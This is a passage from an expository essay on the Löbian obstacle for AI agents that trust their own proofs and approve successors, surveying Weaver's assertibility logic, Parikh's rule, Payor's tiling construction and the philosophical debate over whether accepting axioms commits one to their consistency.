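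The logic is intuitionistic, so the agent may not assume "X or not-X" (the law of excluded middle) for every sentence X. It may assume this for ordinary arithmetic, but not for sentences that contain □, because arguments can refer to one another. If the validity of each depends on the other, there may be no fact about which of them are valid.

The converse of capture, □A → A, is missing. Weaver calls it *release*. It seems obvious that whatever we have a perfect justification for is true. But release would vouch for all justifications at once, including those that rely on release. The liar sentence shows that this circularity is harmful. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". With release, an agent could reason as follows:

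1. □L → L, by release.
2. □L → not-□L, from line 1 and the definition of L.
3. not-□L, from line 2.
4. L, from line 3 and the definition of L.
5. □L, from line 4 by capture, which contradicts line 3.

Without release, the agent can still refute L, since L implies not-□L by definition and □L by capture. It can therefore prove □(not-L). If L were assertible as well, 0 = 1 would be assertible, which is uncomfortable but not a contradiction. With the law of excluded middle, the agent would have to conclude outright that 0 = 1 is assertible, because either □L holds, which makes 0 = 1 assertible, or not-□L holds, which is the refuted sentence L.

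The agent can't have release even for the single sentence 0 = 1. Weaver's reason, in *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), is that we have no external guarantee that our growing stock of axioms will always be consistent. The axioms for □ refute "0 = 1 is not assertible". If 0 = 1 were not assertible, L would not be assertible either, and so L would hold. In classical logic it would follow that 0 = 1 *is* assertible. Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow that step, and Weaver, in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025), takes the result to mean only that we can't rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible.

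### What the system proves about itself

Let T□ be T with these axioms added and with induction extended to properties that mention □. It also has a *jump axiom*, which states that all the other axioms of T□ are assertible. Weaver proves that T□ then has two theorems about itself:

*for every A, if T□ proves A, then □A* (assertible soundness)

*□Con(T□)* (assertible consistency).

The first is proved in T□ by going line by line through an arbitrary proof. By the jump axiom, the other axioms are assertible, and by capture, so is the jump axiom. Every other line follows from earlier ones by modus ponens (from A and A → B, derive B), and by the fifth axiom for □, B is assertible if A and A → B are. So every line of the proof is assertible, including the last. Assertible consistency then follows by the argument in the third case. For each n, T□ proves that n does not code a contradiction in T□,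 so each of these sentences is assertible. By the third axiom, "no number codes a contradiction in T□" is assertible too.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because T□ proves □Con(T□) and not Con(T□).

These two results would be worth little on their own, because calling every sentence assertible would satisfy all the axioms for □. Weaver uses this fact to show that if T is consistent, so is T□. □A has some value as a reason for acting because of a further theorem, which we can call the safety theorem: if T is sound, then T□ proves no false sentence of arithmetic, and it does not prove that any such sentence is assertible, assertibly assertible, or so on to any finite depth.

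The proof rejects sentences in rounds. Round 0 rejects every false sentence of arithmetic but nothing of the form □A. Each later round rejects □A if the round before it rejected A. A round rejects an implication if, in that round or an earlier one, its second half had been rejected and its first half had not. Capture is never rejected, because □A is never rejected before A is. Release for 0 = 1 is rejected in round 0, because that round rejects 0 = 1 but not □(0 = 1). If T is sound, no round rejects an axiom of T□, and modus ponens never leads from sentences that are never rejected to one that is, so no theorem of T□ is ever rejected. If A is a false arithmetical sentence, A is rejected in round 0, □A in round 1 and □□A in round 2, so none of them is a theorem.

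Round 0 also rejects every sentence of the form "A is not assertible". If T is sound, an agent can therefore never prove that a sentence is not assertible. A designer who added a safeguard such as "act only if disaster is not assertible" would get an agent that never acts.

### The licensing rule

Under Weaver's *box rule*, □A licenses any action that A licenses. In the first two cases, the agent has proved that A is provable in T and hence in T□. Assertible soundness then gives □A, so the agent may launch the ship. In the third case, it knows that each B(n) is provable, so each B(n) is assertible, and by the third axiom "for every n, B(n)" is assertible too. In the fourth, it has "A or Prov(A)". □A follows either way, from A by capture or from Prov(A) by assertible soundness.

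Under this rule, the agent can go from Prov(A) to □A but not back, and it can't turn □A → □B into □(A → B). So it can't turn Gödel's theorem into the claim that PA is inconsistent, as it could if it were allowed to delete references to provability.

The box rule allows every action that the conditional rule allows. If T proves Con(T) → Works(a), it also proves "Works(a) or Prov(Works(a))", as with the exploding machine, so the fourth case applies again. The box rule also allows actions that work if T□ itself is consistent. If T□ proves Con(T□) → Works(a), that implication is assertible by capture, and since Con(T□) is assertible, so is Works(a). T□ avoids the inconsistency of the self-asserting theory S because it proves only that its consistency is assertible.

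For arithmetical sentences, the axioms even make it possible to say what □A amounts to:

*□A ↔ (A or □(0 = 1)).*

A sentence A is assertible exactly when A is true or 0 = 1 is assertible. If A is true, it is assertible by capture, and if 0 = 1 is assertible, so is every sentence. Conversely, if A is assertible but not true, then not-A is also assertible by capture, and so 0 = 1 is assertible because both A and not-A are. The agent therefore acts when it has proved "this action works, or 0 = 1 is assertible".

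Rewriting this as "if 0 = 1 is not assertible, this action works" would be a serious mistake. The two are equivalent in classical logic, but T□ refutes "0 = 1 is not assertible", so it proves the rewritten version for every action.

### How much the rule assumes

Weaver points out that consistency of T is not enough for the safety theorem. Let T be the theory that defeated the conditional rule, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". T□ contains PA, so it proves that T□ itself proves 0 = 1. By assertible soundness it proves □(0 = 1), and every sentence becomes assertible. In the doubling game, the agent would accept the program that self-destructs immediately.

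The box rule also fails for some theories with which the conditional rule remains safe for goals such as "never do harm". Take PA with the added axiom "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent". An agent under the conditional rule won't accept the self-destructing program, because T + Con(T) is consistent. Under the box rule, the agent can argue as follows:

1. PA proves not-Con(PA). This is equivalent to the added axiom.
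2. □(not-Con(PA)), from line 1 by assertible soundness.
3. □Con(PA), because Con(T□) is assertible and implies Con(PA).
4. □(0 = 1), from lines 2 and 3.

So this agent does accept the program. The box rule permits more than the conditional rule does, and less falsehood in T is enough to make it permit everything.

If T is sound, neither problem arises, and the box rule is safe for any goal that arithmetic can express, including "eventually succeed". But the agent can't prove the safety theorem for its own system, since that would include proving Con(T□). Its code launches the ship because it has proved that the ship's safety is assertible. It is the designer who believes that launching on that basis is wise, and the designer has to accept that T is sound.

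Weaver argues for the rule on the grounds that proofs of A, of □A and of □□A all express trust in A. This explains why an agent that trusted its own reasoning would adopt the rule, but it doesn't show that the trust is deserved. The rule is better seen as a way to give the agent the designer's trust in T without making T□ inconsistent. This is useful to someone who already accepts T as sound, because the agent can now act in all four cases, but it offers no new evidence to someone who doubts T.

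The agent can't infer that a statement is true from its being assertible. It can still reason from what it has found, since □A and □(A → B) give □B, but its conclusions are still only assertible. Weaver considered letting the agent infer A once it has proved □A. This rule is weaker than release because the agent can't use it when □A is only an assumption. With the rule, the agent could prove Con(T□), but that covers only the system without the rule. In the enlarged system, if the proof of a theorem A uses the rule k times, the guarantee is A preceded by k + 1 boxes instead of one. Weaver left the rule out to keep assertible soundness simple.

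### Handing the action over

An assistant only reports theorems, and the agent decides what to do with them. A successor acts on its own, so the parent has to approve all its decisions in advance. Suppose the successor acts when T□ proves □A, and the parent also needs □A. The parent would have to prove "if T□ proves □A, then □A", which brings back the Löbian obstacle. Assertible soundness gives □□A, but the parent needs □A.

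The full box rule accepts any number of boxes, but that doesn't help the parent approve a copy. The parent knows only that the copy will have proved A with some number of boxes, and the rule doesn't cover an unknown number. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky raised this objection to the simpler scheme.

In the interview, Weaver's answer is to count boxes and have each successor accept one fewer than its parent. A parent that accepts nine boxes can build a successor that accepts only eight, because the parent can accept with nine boxes whatever the successor proves with eight. That successor can build one that accepts seven. All these agents reason in the same T□, so none loses deductive strength, but the chain is finite.

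To make it endless, Weaver adds constants κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, with axioms that set each constant to one more than the next (κ1 = κ2 + 1). The first agent needs κ1 boxes, the second κ2, and each can approve the next. Like the axioms K > 1, K > 2 and so on in the last section, these create no contradiction, but no whole numbers satisfy all of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as some unspecified very large number, as in Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism.

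Weaver assumes that versions of assertible soundness and the safety theorem still hold for the enlarged system. They can't both hold, as a short argument from Weaver's own axioms shows:

1. For every n, the system proves that κ1 is at least n, by using the first n of the new axioms. The system can prove this fact about itself.
2. For every n, "κ1 is at least n" is assertible, by assertible soundness.
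3. "κ1 is at least as large as every number" is assertible, by the third axiom for □.
4. The system refutes that sentence, because κ1 + 1 is larger than κ1. So 0 = 1 is assertible.

Every sentence is then assertible to any degree the agents require, and each agent may take any action. The axiom that solved the third case by combining infinitely many justifications into one also exposes the impossible constants. Chains of a fixed length avoid the problem because ordinary numbers can replace the constants.

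Weaver thought that an endless chain probably needed some kind of nonstandard device, unless someone changed the problem. Weaver told Muehlhauser that "something essential is missing from our current problem description", and preferred parametric polymorphism among the directions then available. The paper also suggests a more modest arrangement, in which the second agent may prove theorems but not act, or a machine may rewrite only certain parts of its own code. The successor is then an assistant again, and the box rule already lets the agent act on an assistant's proofs.

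## Acting as if the axioms are sound

An agent that follows the plain rule doesn't need Weaver's licence or any other view about its own proofs. Nothing in its axioms or code states that T is sound, although it behaves as if it believed this. In the paper that prompted Weaver's, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remarked that an agent which "acts as if" set theory is true doesn't seem incoherent. Mathematicians do much the same, and whether they are entitled to is a separate, philosophical question. But a designer could build "acting as if T is sound" into an agent in two ways, one of which makes the agent's axioms inconsistent.

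### A rule and an axiom

Suppose the agent has proved that T has a proof of A, but doesn't have that proof. To let it go on to A, the designer could give T an axiom for every sentence A:

*if Prov(A), then A.*

Or the designer could add a rule of inference:

*having proved Prov(A), conclude A.*

Parikh's rule, which Rohit Parikh introduced in 1971, lets an agent conclude A once "A is provable" is a theorem. The agent can't use the rule in an argument that merely supposes that A is provable, as it could with the axiom "if A is provable, then A".

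The proof of Löb's theorem works with the axiom but not with the rule alone. Line 7 of the proof is "if S is provable, then A is provable." With the axiom, we can derive "if S is provable, then A" from that line, and A itself three lines later. With only the rule, the proof stops at line 7, because the rule requires a proof of Prov(A), and line 7 gives Prov(A) only on the condition that S is provable. So T would prove every A if it had the axiom for every A, but the rule can be harmless.

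If T is Σ1-sound, the rule adds no theorems, as *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) notes. Prov(A) is a Σ1 statement, so if T proves it, it is true, which means T has an ordinary proof of A. The rule can still save the agent time. According to *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, some theorems have much shorter proofs with the rule than without it, which helps when the ordinary proof is too long to write out.

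The designer can also leave T unchanged and put the step into the agent's decision procedure, so that the agent takes action a when T proves Prov(Works(a)). This is the simplest licence Weaver considered. If T is Σ1-sound, this rule allows exactly the actions that the plain rule allows.

Consistency isn't enough to make Parikh's rule safe. If T is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", then T proves Prov(0 = 1), and the rule turns this into 0 = 1. Each use of the rule removes one Prov, so the rule leads to a contradiction exactly when T proves one of the sentences Prov(0 = 1), Prov(Prov(0 = 1)) and so on. T proves the nth of these exactly when T(n), the nth theory in Turing's progression, is inconsistent. An agent that uses the rule therefore relies on the consistency of every finite stage of the progression, even though it has none of Turing's consistency statements among its axioms.

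A Σ1-sound T can't prove that the rule adds nothing:

1. Suppose T proved this. Then T would prove "if Prov(Prov(0 = 1)), then Prov(0 = 1)".
2. This has the form "if Prov(B), then B", where B is the sentence Prov(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, T would prove B.
3. B is a false Σ1 statement, so a Σ1-sound T doesn't prove it.

The rule must also refer to provability in T alone, not in T with the rule added. Let R be T together with the rule "having proved that R proves A, conclude A". R proves "if R proves that R proves A, then R proves A", because one more use of the rule turns a proof of "R proves A" into a proof of A. By Löb's theorem for R, R proves "R proves A", and by the rule, R proves A. The argument holds for every A, so R is inconsistent. An agent may safely act on "T proves that this works", but not on "I, with all my habits of reasoning, would conclude that this works".

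### Where the rule stops

In the doubling game, suppose the parent reads in a log that a successor has already accepted a program q. The successor accepts only what T proves safe, so the parent can prove Prov(q is safe) and, by the rule, conclude that q is safe. The parent can check any number of the successor's decisions this way, one after another.

But the parent has to decide about the successor before there is a log. It can then prove only that if the successor accepts q, T proves q safe. The rule doesn't help here, because the parent has proved Prov(q is safe) only conditionally. Letting the agent use the rule inside a conditional would bring back the axiom, because T trivially proves "if Prov(A), then Prov(A)", and applying the rule to the second half would give "if Prov(A), then A".

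Acting as if T is sound therefore leaves the Löbian obstacle where it was.

### Beliefs about the logic from outside it

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, the LessWrong post by Morgan Rogers that proposed a belief in soundness held outside the agent's logic, argues that the obstacle is an illusion. Rogers notes that the symbols of a logic L have no meaning of their own, so an agent that uses L to make decisions also needs a semantic map connecting L's formulas to things in its surroundings. Whether L is sound depends on that map. A chess program without the castling rule will sometimes draw false conclusions about a game, even if its logic is much simpler than PA and it makes no mistakes in deduction.

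Rogers compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, the observation that pure logic can't justify our expectations about the consequences of our actions. Any agent that acts on its reasoning must assume that the reasoning fits the world, which Rogers calls a metalogical belief. The agent starts out less than certain of this belief, tests it, and changes its logic or its semantic map when a prediction fails.

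The comparison with Hume captures a real risk, which no theorem about T can remove. But tests are a poor way to find out whether T is Σ1-sound. If T proves that a machine will eventually pay a prize and the machine never does, the agent only ever sees a machine that hasn't paid yet. By contrast, a long enough search would find a contradiction in T if there were one.

In the comments on Rogers's post, Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, asked what the agent it describes does differently, since an agent could have a semantic map and the proofs of the Löbian obstacle would still apply to it. If the belief is an axiom, the agent is reasoning in the stronger logic L′, which has the same problem. Rogers had argued that the belief can't be an axiom of L because L can't describe its own semantic map. Demski agreed, but pointed out that a stronger logic can describe L's map, as the logician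 Alfred Tarski showed.

Rogers replied that the agent's reasoning doesn't change. A chess robot's program doesn't include the assumption that its rules of chess are correct. It also doesn't matter what a subordinate believes, or even whether its other axioms are consistent, as long as it hands over valid proofs in L.

Demski then proposed separating an agent's beliefs, the principles it explicitly endorses, from its "aliefs", the principles that show in its actions. An agent built on L alieves L but doesn't believe it. It can trust another agent only if it believes what the other alieves, so it can't trust an agent like itself. Rogers thought this was a bad definition of trust, because under it no agent trusts itself, and an agent that doesn't trust itself will waste a lot of time second-guessing its own decisions. Demski later said, without having re-read the whole exchange, that it had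 been a mistake to insist on a definition that forces the obstacle to appear.

Rogers and Demski were partly talking about different tasks. Rogers is right about an assistant that searches for proofs, since the agent can check each proof when it arrives. Demski had in mind a successor that acts without asking. Rogers suggested that both agents could reason in L′ but accept only proofs in L. Demski answered that if this restriction also applies to the parent, the parent needs a proof in L that it's all right to let the successor act, which brings back the original obstacle. If the restriction applies only to the successor, the parent has built something weaker than itself.

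Another commenter suggested enclosing the subordinate in a verifier, so that it can act only after a checker accepts its proof. The parent thus delegates the search for proofs but keeps the decision. Amin's gates work this way, and the arrangement seems good as long as nobody needs to replace the checker.

### Recognising one's own code

An agent can also avoid making any general claim about proofs by treating its own code as a special case. A player in the doubling game can recognise exact copies of itself if it is written as a *quine*, a program that can reproduce its own source code. But if Quirrell represents the part of an AI that proposes improvements, as Fallenstein suggests in the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, this player rejects any proposal that would change its code.

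Wei Dai, a commenter, found a more flexible version. As the discussion describes it, Dai's player accepts a program p if it can prove two things:

- p never self-destructs on its own move.
- For every q, if p accepts q, then I accept q.

An exact copy trivially meets the second condition. The player should also accept faster or shorter versions of itself if it can prove that they make the same choices. It only has to show that p's choices are no worse than its own, not that its own are good. This resembles the relative consistency proofs of set theory, which show that if the old axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when a new one is added.

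If T is Σ1-sound, the player is in fact safe. Suppose the player accepts p, and p accepts q. T can verify by calculation that p accepts q, so by the second condition T proves that the player accepts q. Since this is a Σ1 statement, it is true. The same reasoning applies to whatever q accepts, and so on. The player would therefore accept every program in the chain, and by the first condition none of them self-destructs.

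The second condition is also the main weakness of this approach. Fallenstein objected that forbidding a successor to do anything you wouldn't do is rather limiting if you want it to be better than you. The condition can even exclude close variants of the agent. One commenter thought that Dai's player would accept a version of itself that used a different theory, but another noticed that each version compares candidates with its own code, so the two versions search for proofs of different sentences.

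Yudkowsky's objection, that the exception for "self" doesn't cover a copy made of transistors, applies to both players because their rule is about accepting source code. An agent that orders parts and assembles a computer takes many ordinary actions, which it has to judge by their predicted consequences. One consequence is that a program like itself will start making decisions, and the agent has no special permission to count this as good. The designer could extend the permission to every physical process that amounts to running the agent's code, but the agent would then no longer choose its actions only by their consequences. Yudkowsky still thought such approaches were worth exploring.

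The same discussion, at a workshop in April 2013, produced a condition for a satisfactory solution. The parent should reason about "every action the successor might take" without going through the successor's possible actions and sensor readings one at a time. The number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the successor, so a parent that had to list them could approve only successors much smaller than itself. Dai's second condition meets this requirement because it is a statement about every q. However, a successor that satisfies Dai's condition can be faster than its parent without being more willing to take risks.

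### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* also lets an agent accept its own copies, but doesn't treat its code as special. Under Payor's revised definition, a bot is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors. The parent therefore has to prove only that later proofs of goodness will exist.

Payor credits the idea to a commenter called Giles, who wrote thirteen years earlier. A comment below Fallenstein's post describes a similar scheme, in which a program is "quasi-safe" if it doesn't self-destruct at step 0, PA proves that it doesn't at step 1, PA proves that PA proves that it doesn't at step 2, and so on. Payor's version adds a layer of provability for each further successor instead of each further time step.

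Payor tentatively suggests that this works because a proof of fixed length can show that each future decision will come with its own proof, even though it can't show that all future proofs, however long, are sound.

Payor also asks whether the construction is just a form of self-recognition. It seems to be more, since the new bot also accepts the original bot, which has a different definition of "good". One commenter suspected that the new definition, because it refers to itself, might have many solutions, so that bots using different solutions would reject each other. The commenter then withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

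However, the bot rejects a successor that accepts others on a proof that a proof of their goodness exists. Payor gives this as an example of a bot that it ought to accept, and the reason for the failure goes back to Parikh's rule. To approve this successor, the parent has to prove, for every Y:

*if Prov(Prov(Y is good)), then Prov(Y is good).*

Let Y be a bot that refuses chocolate. T proves that Y isn't good, so Prov(Y is good) is equivalent to Prov(0 = 1). The sentence "if Prov(Prov(Y is good)), then Prov(Y is good)" therefore becomes "if Prov(Prov(0 = 1)), then Prov(0 = 1)", which T can't prove if it is Σ1-sound. The successor uses a form of Parikh's rule, which is harmless if T is Σ1-sound, but the parent can't prove that T is Σ1-sound.

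Payor assumes that T is sound to conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate. Σ1-soundness is enough if a calculation can show which successors a bot accepts and whether it takes the chocolate. The first bot accepts the second only if T proves the second good. If the second accepts a third, T can prove that it does, and so T proves that the third is provably good. That the third is provably good is a Σ1 statement, so it is true if T is Σ1-sound, and T therefore proves the third good as well. Repeating this argument shows that, for each bot in the chain, T proves that it takes the chocolate. These conclusions are true because a consistent theory can't prove a false statement about the result of a calculation. The designer therefore needs exactly as much trust in T as Parikh's rule requires.

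The method works much less well for goals of the form "eventually succeed", because it brings back the procrastination paradox. Suppose we call an agent good if it presses the button now or hands over to a successor that is provably good. Consider a program that always waits and hands over to an exact copy of itself. It is good if and only if T proves that it is good, and T can prove this equivalence from the code. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that the program is good, although it never presses the button. Replacing "the successor is good" with "the successor is provably good" was harmless when the bots had to take the chocolate at every step, but here it removes the requirement that some agent eventually act.

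Payor also calls the construction brittle because it depends on being able to insert one more layer of provability just before the successor starts its own search for proofs. An agent in a less tidy situation might have nowhere to insert that layer. Payor would prefer a theory of self-knowledge that implied the extra layer, so it need not be added by hand.

### Knowing less about one's own beliefs

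Löb's theorem needs three facts about provability, P1, P2 and P3 in the proof above. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives up the third. The paper is about epistemic and doxastic logics, which describe what an agent knows or believes. In most of them, an agent knows every theorem of the logic (which corresponds to P1), knows what follows by modus ponens from two things it knows (P2), and knows that it knows whatever it knows (P3), a property called positive introspection.

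If the agent can also think about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its knowledge. These logics have an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and by P1 the agent knows every instance of that axiom. It therefore knows every sentence, including 0 = 1. Ahrenbach calls this a crash and finds it in S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, and in S4, which Jaakko Hintikka preferred. KD45, the standard logic of belief, replaces the truth axiom with the weaker assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction, but by Löb's theorem the agent then believes one.

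The two logics in Ahrenbach's paper drop positive introspection, so their agents may believe something without believing that they believe it. The logics keep the axiom that knowledge is true. Ahrenbach notes that dropping it would go against the whole history of Western philosophy, and leaves that option for others to defend. In the first logic, an agent believes A only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know A. The second logic is weaker and requires only that the agent doesn't know that it fails to know A. A stronger condition, that the agent believes A only if it believes that it knows A, would bring back positive introspection for belief, and with it Löb's theorem.

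Both logics avoid Löb's theorem, but self-reference still makes them inconsistent. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent doesn't know D".

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent doesn't know D. Therefore the agent doesn't know D.
2. Line 1 is what D states, so D is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows D, which contradicts line 1.

This short argument uses only the axiom that knowledge is true and the principle that the agent knows every theorem, and Ahrenbach keeps both. It doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach also insists that any human-like agent can understand sentences of this kind, so D can't be excluded. Neither logic has a truth axiom for belief, so the argument doesn't apply there, and a logic of belief without positive introspection may still be workable.

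Dropping introspection (P3) wouldn't help an agent that acts on proofs in T, because P3 is then a theorem about T, not an assumption that a designer can drop. Ahrenbach has in mind agents that learn about the outside world from incomplete evidence, whose beliefs need not be the theorems of any fixed list of axioms. Losing introspection would make delegation harder even for them, because an agent that can't always tell what it believes will have more trouble predicting what a successor with the same beliefs will do.

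## Does accepting axioms commit one to their consistency?

A program can act on proofs in T without any view about T. But a person who believes every axiom of PA, uses them daily and has no view on whether PA is consistent seems to be withholding a judgment they have reason to make. Many philosophers conclude that accepting the axioms already commits a person to Con(PA), although PA doesn't prove it. If they are right, anyone who accepts the axioms has already granted the condition in "if my axioms are consistent, this action succeeds".

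### The implicit commitment thesis

The idea comes from Feferman, whose progressions of theories add one reflection principle after another. In 1962 he wrote that a reflection principle, unlike an arbitrary new axiom, expresses "a certain trust" in the earlier axioms. In 1988 he described reflection as finding out what one ought to accept "on the same fundamental grounds" as the theory one started with (both quoted in Horsten 2021, *On Reflection*).

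The *implicit commitment thesis*, named by its critic Walter Dean, states that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory T is thereby committed to further statements, expressible in the theory's own language, that the axioms don't prove. Con(T) is the weakest of the usual examples, and reflection principles are stronger ones. Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, point out that philosophers read "committed" in two ways, either that a person who accepts T *must* also accept Con(T), or that the person *may* accept it without further evidence.

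The most obvious argument for the thesis uses truth. The axioms of T are true, and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so by induction on the length of proofs, everything T proves is true. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, T doesn't prove it. But T can't define truth for all its own sentences, so this argument requires a stronger theory. Brauer (2022) objects in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that the commitment to Con(T) then comes from the added theory of truth, and one has to ask what supports that theory. Brauer and others have therefore looked for arguments that don't mention truth.

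### Certainty and deduction

Brauer calls a statement mathematically certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist don't count. In this sense 1 + 1 = 2 is certain, but the primality of a large number that has only passed a probabilistic test is not, because the test has a known error rate. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

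1. It is certain that if the axioms of T hold and T proves A, then A holds.
2. If it is certain that B implies C, and B is certain, then C is certain.
3. So if the axioms of T are certain, it is certain that if T proves A, then A holds.

If A is 0 = 1, it follows that Con(T) is certain. The idea is that any reason to doubt A is also a reason to doubt the axioms from which A follows.

The argument depends mostly on line 1, which looks trivial. Suppose T has only finitely many axioms. If T proved line 1 for every A, it would also prove "if Prov(A), then A" for every A, since it proves its own axioms. By Löb's theorem, T would then be inconsistent. If T has infinitely many axioms, as PA does, no single sentence of arithmetic even states that they all hold. So anyone who is certain of line 1 is certain of something beyond T. Brauer answers that the person needn't be able to state or derive line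 1, because the argument describes how their reasons are related and isn't a proof they have to carry out. That is plausible for people, but an agent whose only reasons are proofs in T doesn't have line 1 among its reasons.

The argument also implies that nobody can be certain that a particular mechanically checkable list of axioms proves exactly the statements that are mathematically certain. If someone were, then by the argument the list's consistency would be certain too. But the list doesn't prove its own consistency, so it would fail to prove something that is certain.

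Brauer's argument also covers only theories that are beyond mathematical doubt. Brauer defends the example of Robinson arithmetic, which has a handful of simple axioms about 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order, without induction. Replacing "certain" with "justified" would not extend the argument to theories like set theory, in which people have good but incomplete confidence. Brauer explains that if justification always passed from axioms to whatever they prove, a justified believer in an inconsistent theory would also be justified in believing 0 = 1. Nobody is justified in believing that, so nobody could ever have had a justified belief in an inconsistent theory. This is too strict for any ordinary notion of justification, because people can have good reasons for axioms that later turn out to conflict.

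### Two principles of commitment

Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, start from two principles about commitment itself:

- *Invariance.* If a simple procedure turns every proof in U into a proof in T, and a weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then accepting T carries every commitment that accepting U carries.
- *Axiomatic reflection.* If a weak theory of arithmetic proves that A(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then accepting T commits one to "for every n, A(n)".

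Together the two principles lead to Con(T), although neither refers to consistency, or to provability in T beyond the comparison of two theories. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

1. T proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, as in the third of Weaver's cases. A weak theory can verify this for all n at once.
2. Let U be the theory whose axioms are those of the weak theory together with every sentence C(n). By line 1, a simple procedure turns each proof in U into a proof in T.
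3. By invariance, accepting T carries all the commitments of accepting U.
4. Every C(n) is an axiom of U, so by axiomatic reflection, accepting U commits one to "for every n, C(n)". This is Con(T).
5. Accepting T therefore commits one to Con(T).

The full argument replaces C(n) with the sentences "if n codes a proof of A(m) in T, then A(m)". It yields the principle, now called *uniform reflection*, that Feferman added at each step of his 1962 progressions. In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), the same two logicians repeat the step along the ordinals, as Feferman did.

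Each principle is harmless alone, since invariance holds even if accepting T commits one to nothing beyond T's theorems, and axiomatic reflection adds nothing to PA in its usual axiomatisation. Łełyk and Nicolai argue that both principles also preserve justification, so anyone with a justified belief in the axioms also has a justified belief in uniform reflection. Their main reason is that a simple check settles whether a sentence is an axiom, but no such check settles whether it is provable. Generalising over axioms therefore seems much safer than generalising over theorems.

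That defence is convincing for theories with ordinary axioms, but U's axioms are theorems of T that someone has collected to generalise over them. The agent in Weaver's third case already had all these theorems and still couldn't conclude that they hold for every n, and calling them axioms gives it no new evidence. So a doubter can reasonably accept each principle where it seems obvious but refuse to apply axiomatic reflection to U. The doubter can also point to PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent but refutes its own consistency, so by line 5 anyone who accepts it is committed to a contradiction. Łełyk and Nicolai accept that consequence.

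### Positions that stop at their axioms

Dean objects that some respectable views of mathematics give a person reason to accept certain axioms and nothing more. Dean calls a theory *epistemically stable* if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements the theory doesn't prove.

One example is finitism as William Tait described it. Tait's finitist thinks of numbers as finite sequences and accepts functions built up from such sequences step by step. The finitist can accept all the axioms of PRA, but has no general concept of a function and so can't formulate the claim that every definition in PRA is legitimate. Accepting reflection would also mean giving up finitism. Nicolai and Piazza, in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2019), recall that uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic, a theory weaker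 than PRA, already gives the full induction of PA.

Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures exactly those truths that people can perceive from their grasp of the whole numbers. Recognizing other truths of arithmetic requires further concepts. To see that Con(PA) is true, for example, one needs the concept of a proof in PA, which is not part of grasping the whole numbers. Colclough (2024) reports in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* that Isaacson treats the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem in the same way, because its proof relies on higher-order concepts.

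Brauer replies that the finitist never grasps PRA as a single theory. The thesis applies only to someone who accepts a theory under a description they recognise, so finitism is no counterexample. Brauer concedes more to Isaacson. A very intelligent animal might reason with PA's axioms without the general concept of a proof, and it would not be committed to Con(PA), though people who have the concept are. Łełyk and Nicolai leave even less room for stability, because on their account anyone who can tell what counts as an axiom of the theory already has the commitments. But Horsten agrees with Dean that a person who never goes on to accept the theory's consistency isn't irrational.

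If Brauer is right, a position is stable only as long as its holder doesn't consider the theory as a whole. An agent that reasons about successors can't avoid doing so, because it works from the start with a description of T and the concept of a proof in T.

Nicolai and Piazza propose a weaker thesis that even Dean's examples satisfy. They hold that everyone who accepts T has the same minimal commitments, which they call its *semantic core*. The core adds the word "true" to the language, together with principles such as "all the axioms of T are true". Colclough explains that for suitable theories this core proves nothing new in the original language. The obvious argument for Con(T) also starts from the truth of the axioms, but it then uses induction for the property of being true, which the core doesn't include. Nicolai and Piazza think that whether to extend induction to the new word depends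 on why the person accepted T. Someone who thinks that induction holds for every meaningful property will extend it and can then prove Con(T), but someone who accepts induction only for arithmetical properties has no reason to extend it.

Colclough observes that Dean's notion of stability and the original thesis nearly contradict each other, so they can be reconciled only in weakened forms. In those forms, accepting T commits a person to new statements outside T's language, but to none within it that T doesn't already prove. This reconciliation doesn't help an agent decide what to do, because "This action achieves the goal" is an arithmetical sentence, and the semantic core proves no arithmetical sentence that T doesn't already prove.

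### Reflecting too often

If accepting T commits a person to Con(T), then accepting T + Con(T) commits them to the consistency of that theory, and so on. In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) raises the "overthinking objection" that this process may leave someone who accepts a reasonable theory committed to every sentence.

An *unreasonable* theory of this kind is easy to find. PA with the added axiom "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent" stays consistent, as before, when one adds its own consistency statement. But the enlarged theory contains PA + Con(PA), which is inconsistent according to the added axiom, so the enlarged theory proves its own inconsistency. A second reflection step, which adds the enlarged theory's consistency statement, therefore leads to a contradiction.

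Halbach looks for more reasonable examples among theories of truth. One adds to PA a word "true" that can apply to sentences containing that word. It has the natural axioms: "not A" is true exactly when A isn't, "A and B" is true exactly when both are, and "for every n, A(n)" is true exactly when every instance is. This theory proves no new arithmetic, and it proves that all theorems of pure logic are true. We can then add "everything provable from logic and these axioms is true", then the same claim for the enlarged theory, and so on. Every finite stage proves only true statements of arithmetic. But all the finite stages combined prove, for some property, that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, and also that some number lacks it. Adding the claim that everything provable in this combined theory is true leads to a contradiction.

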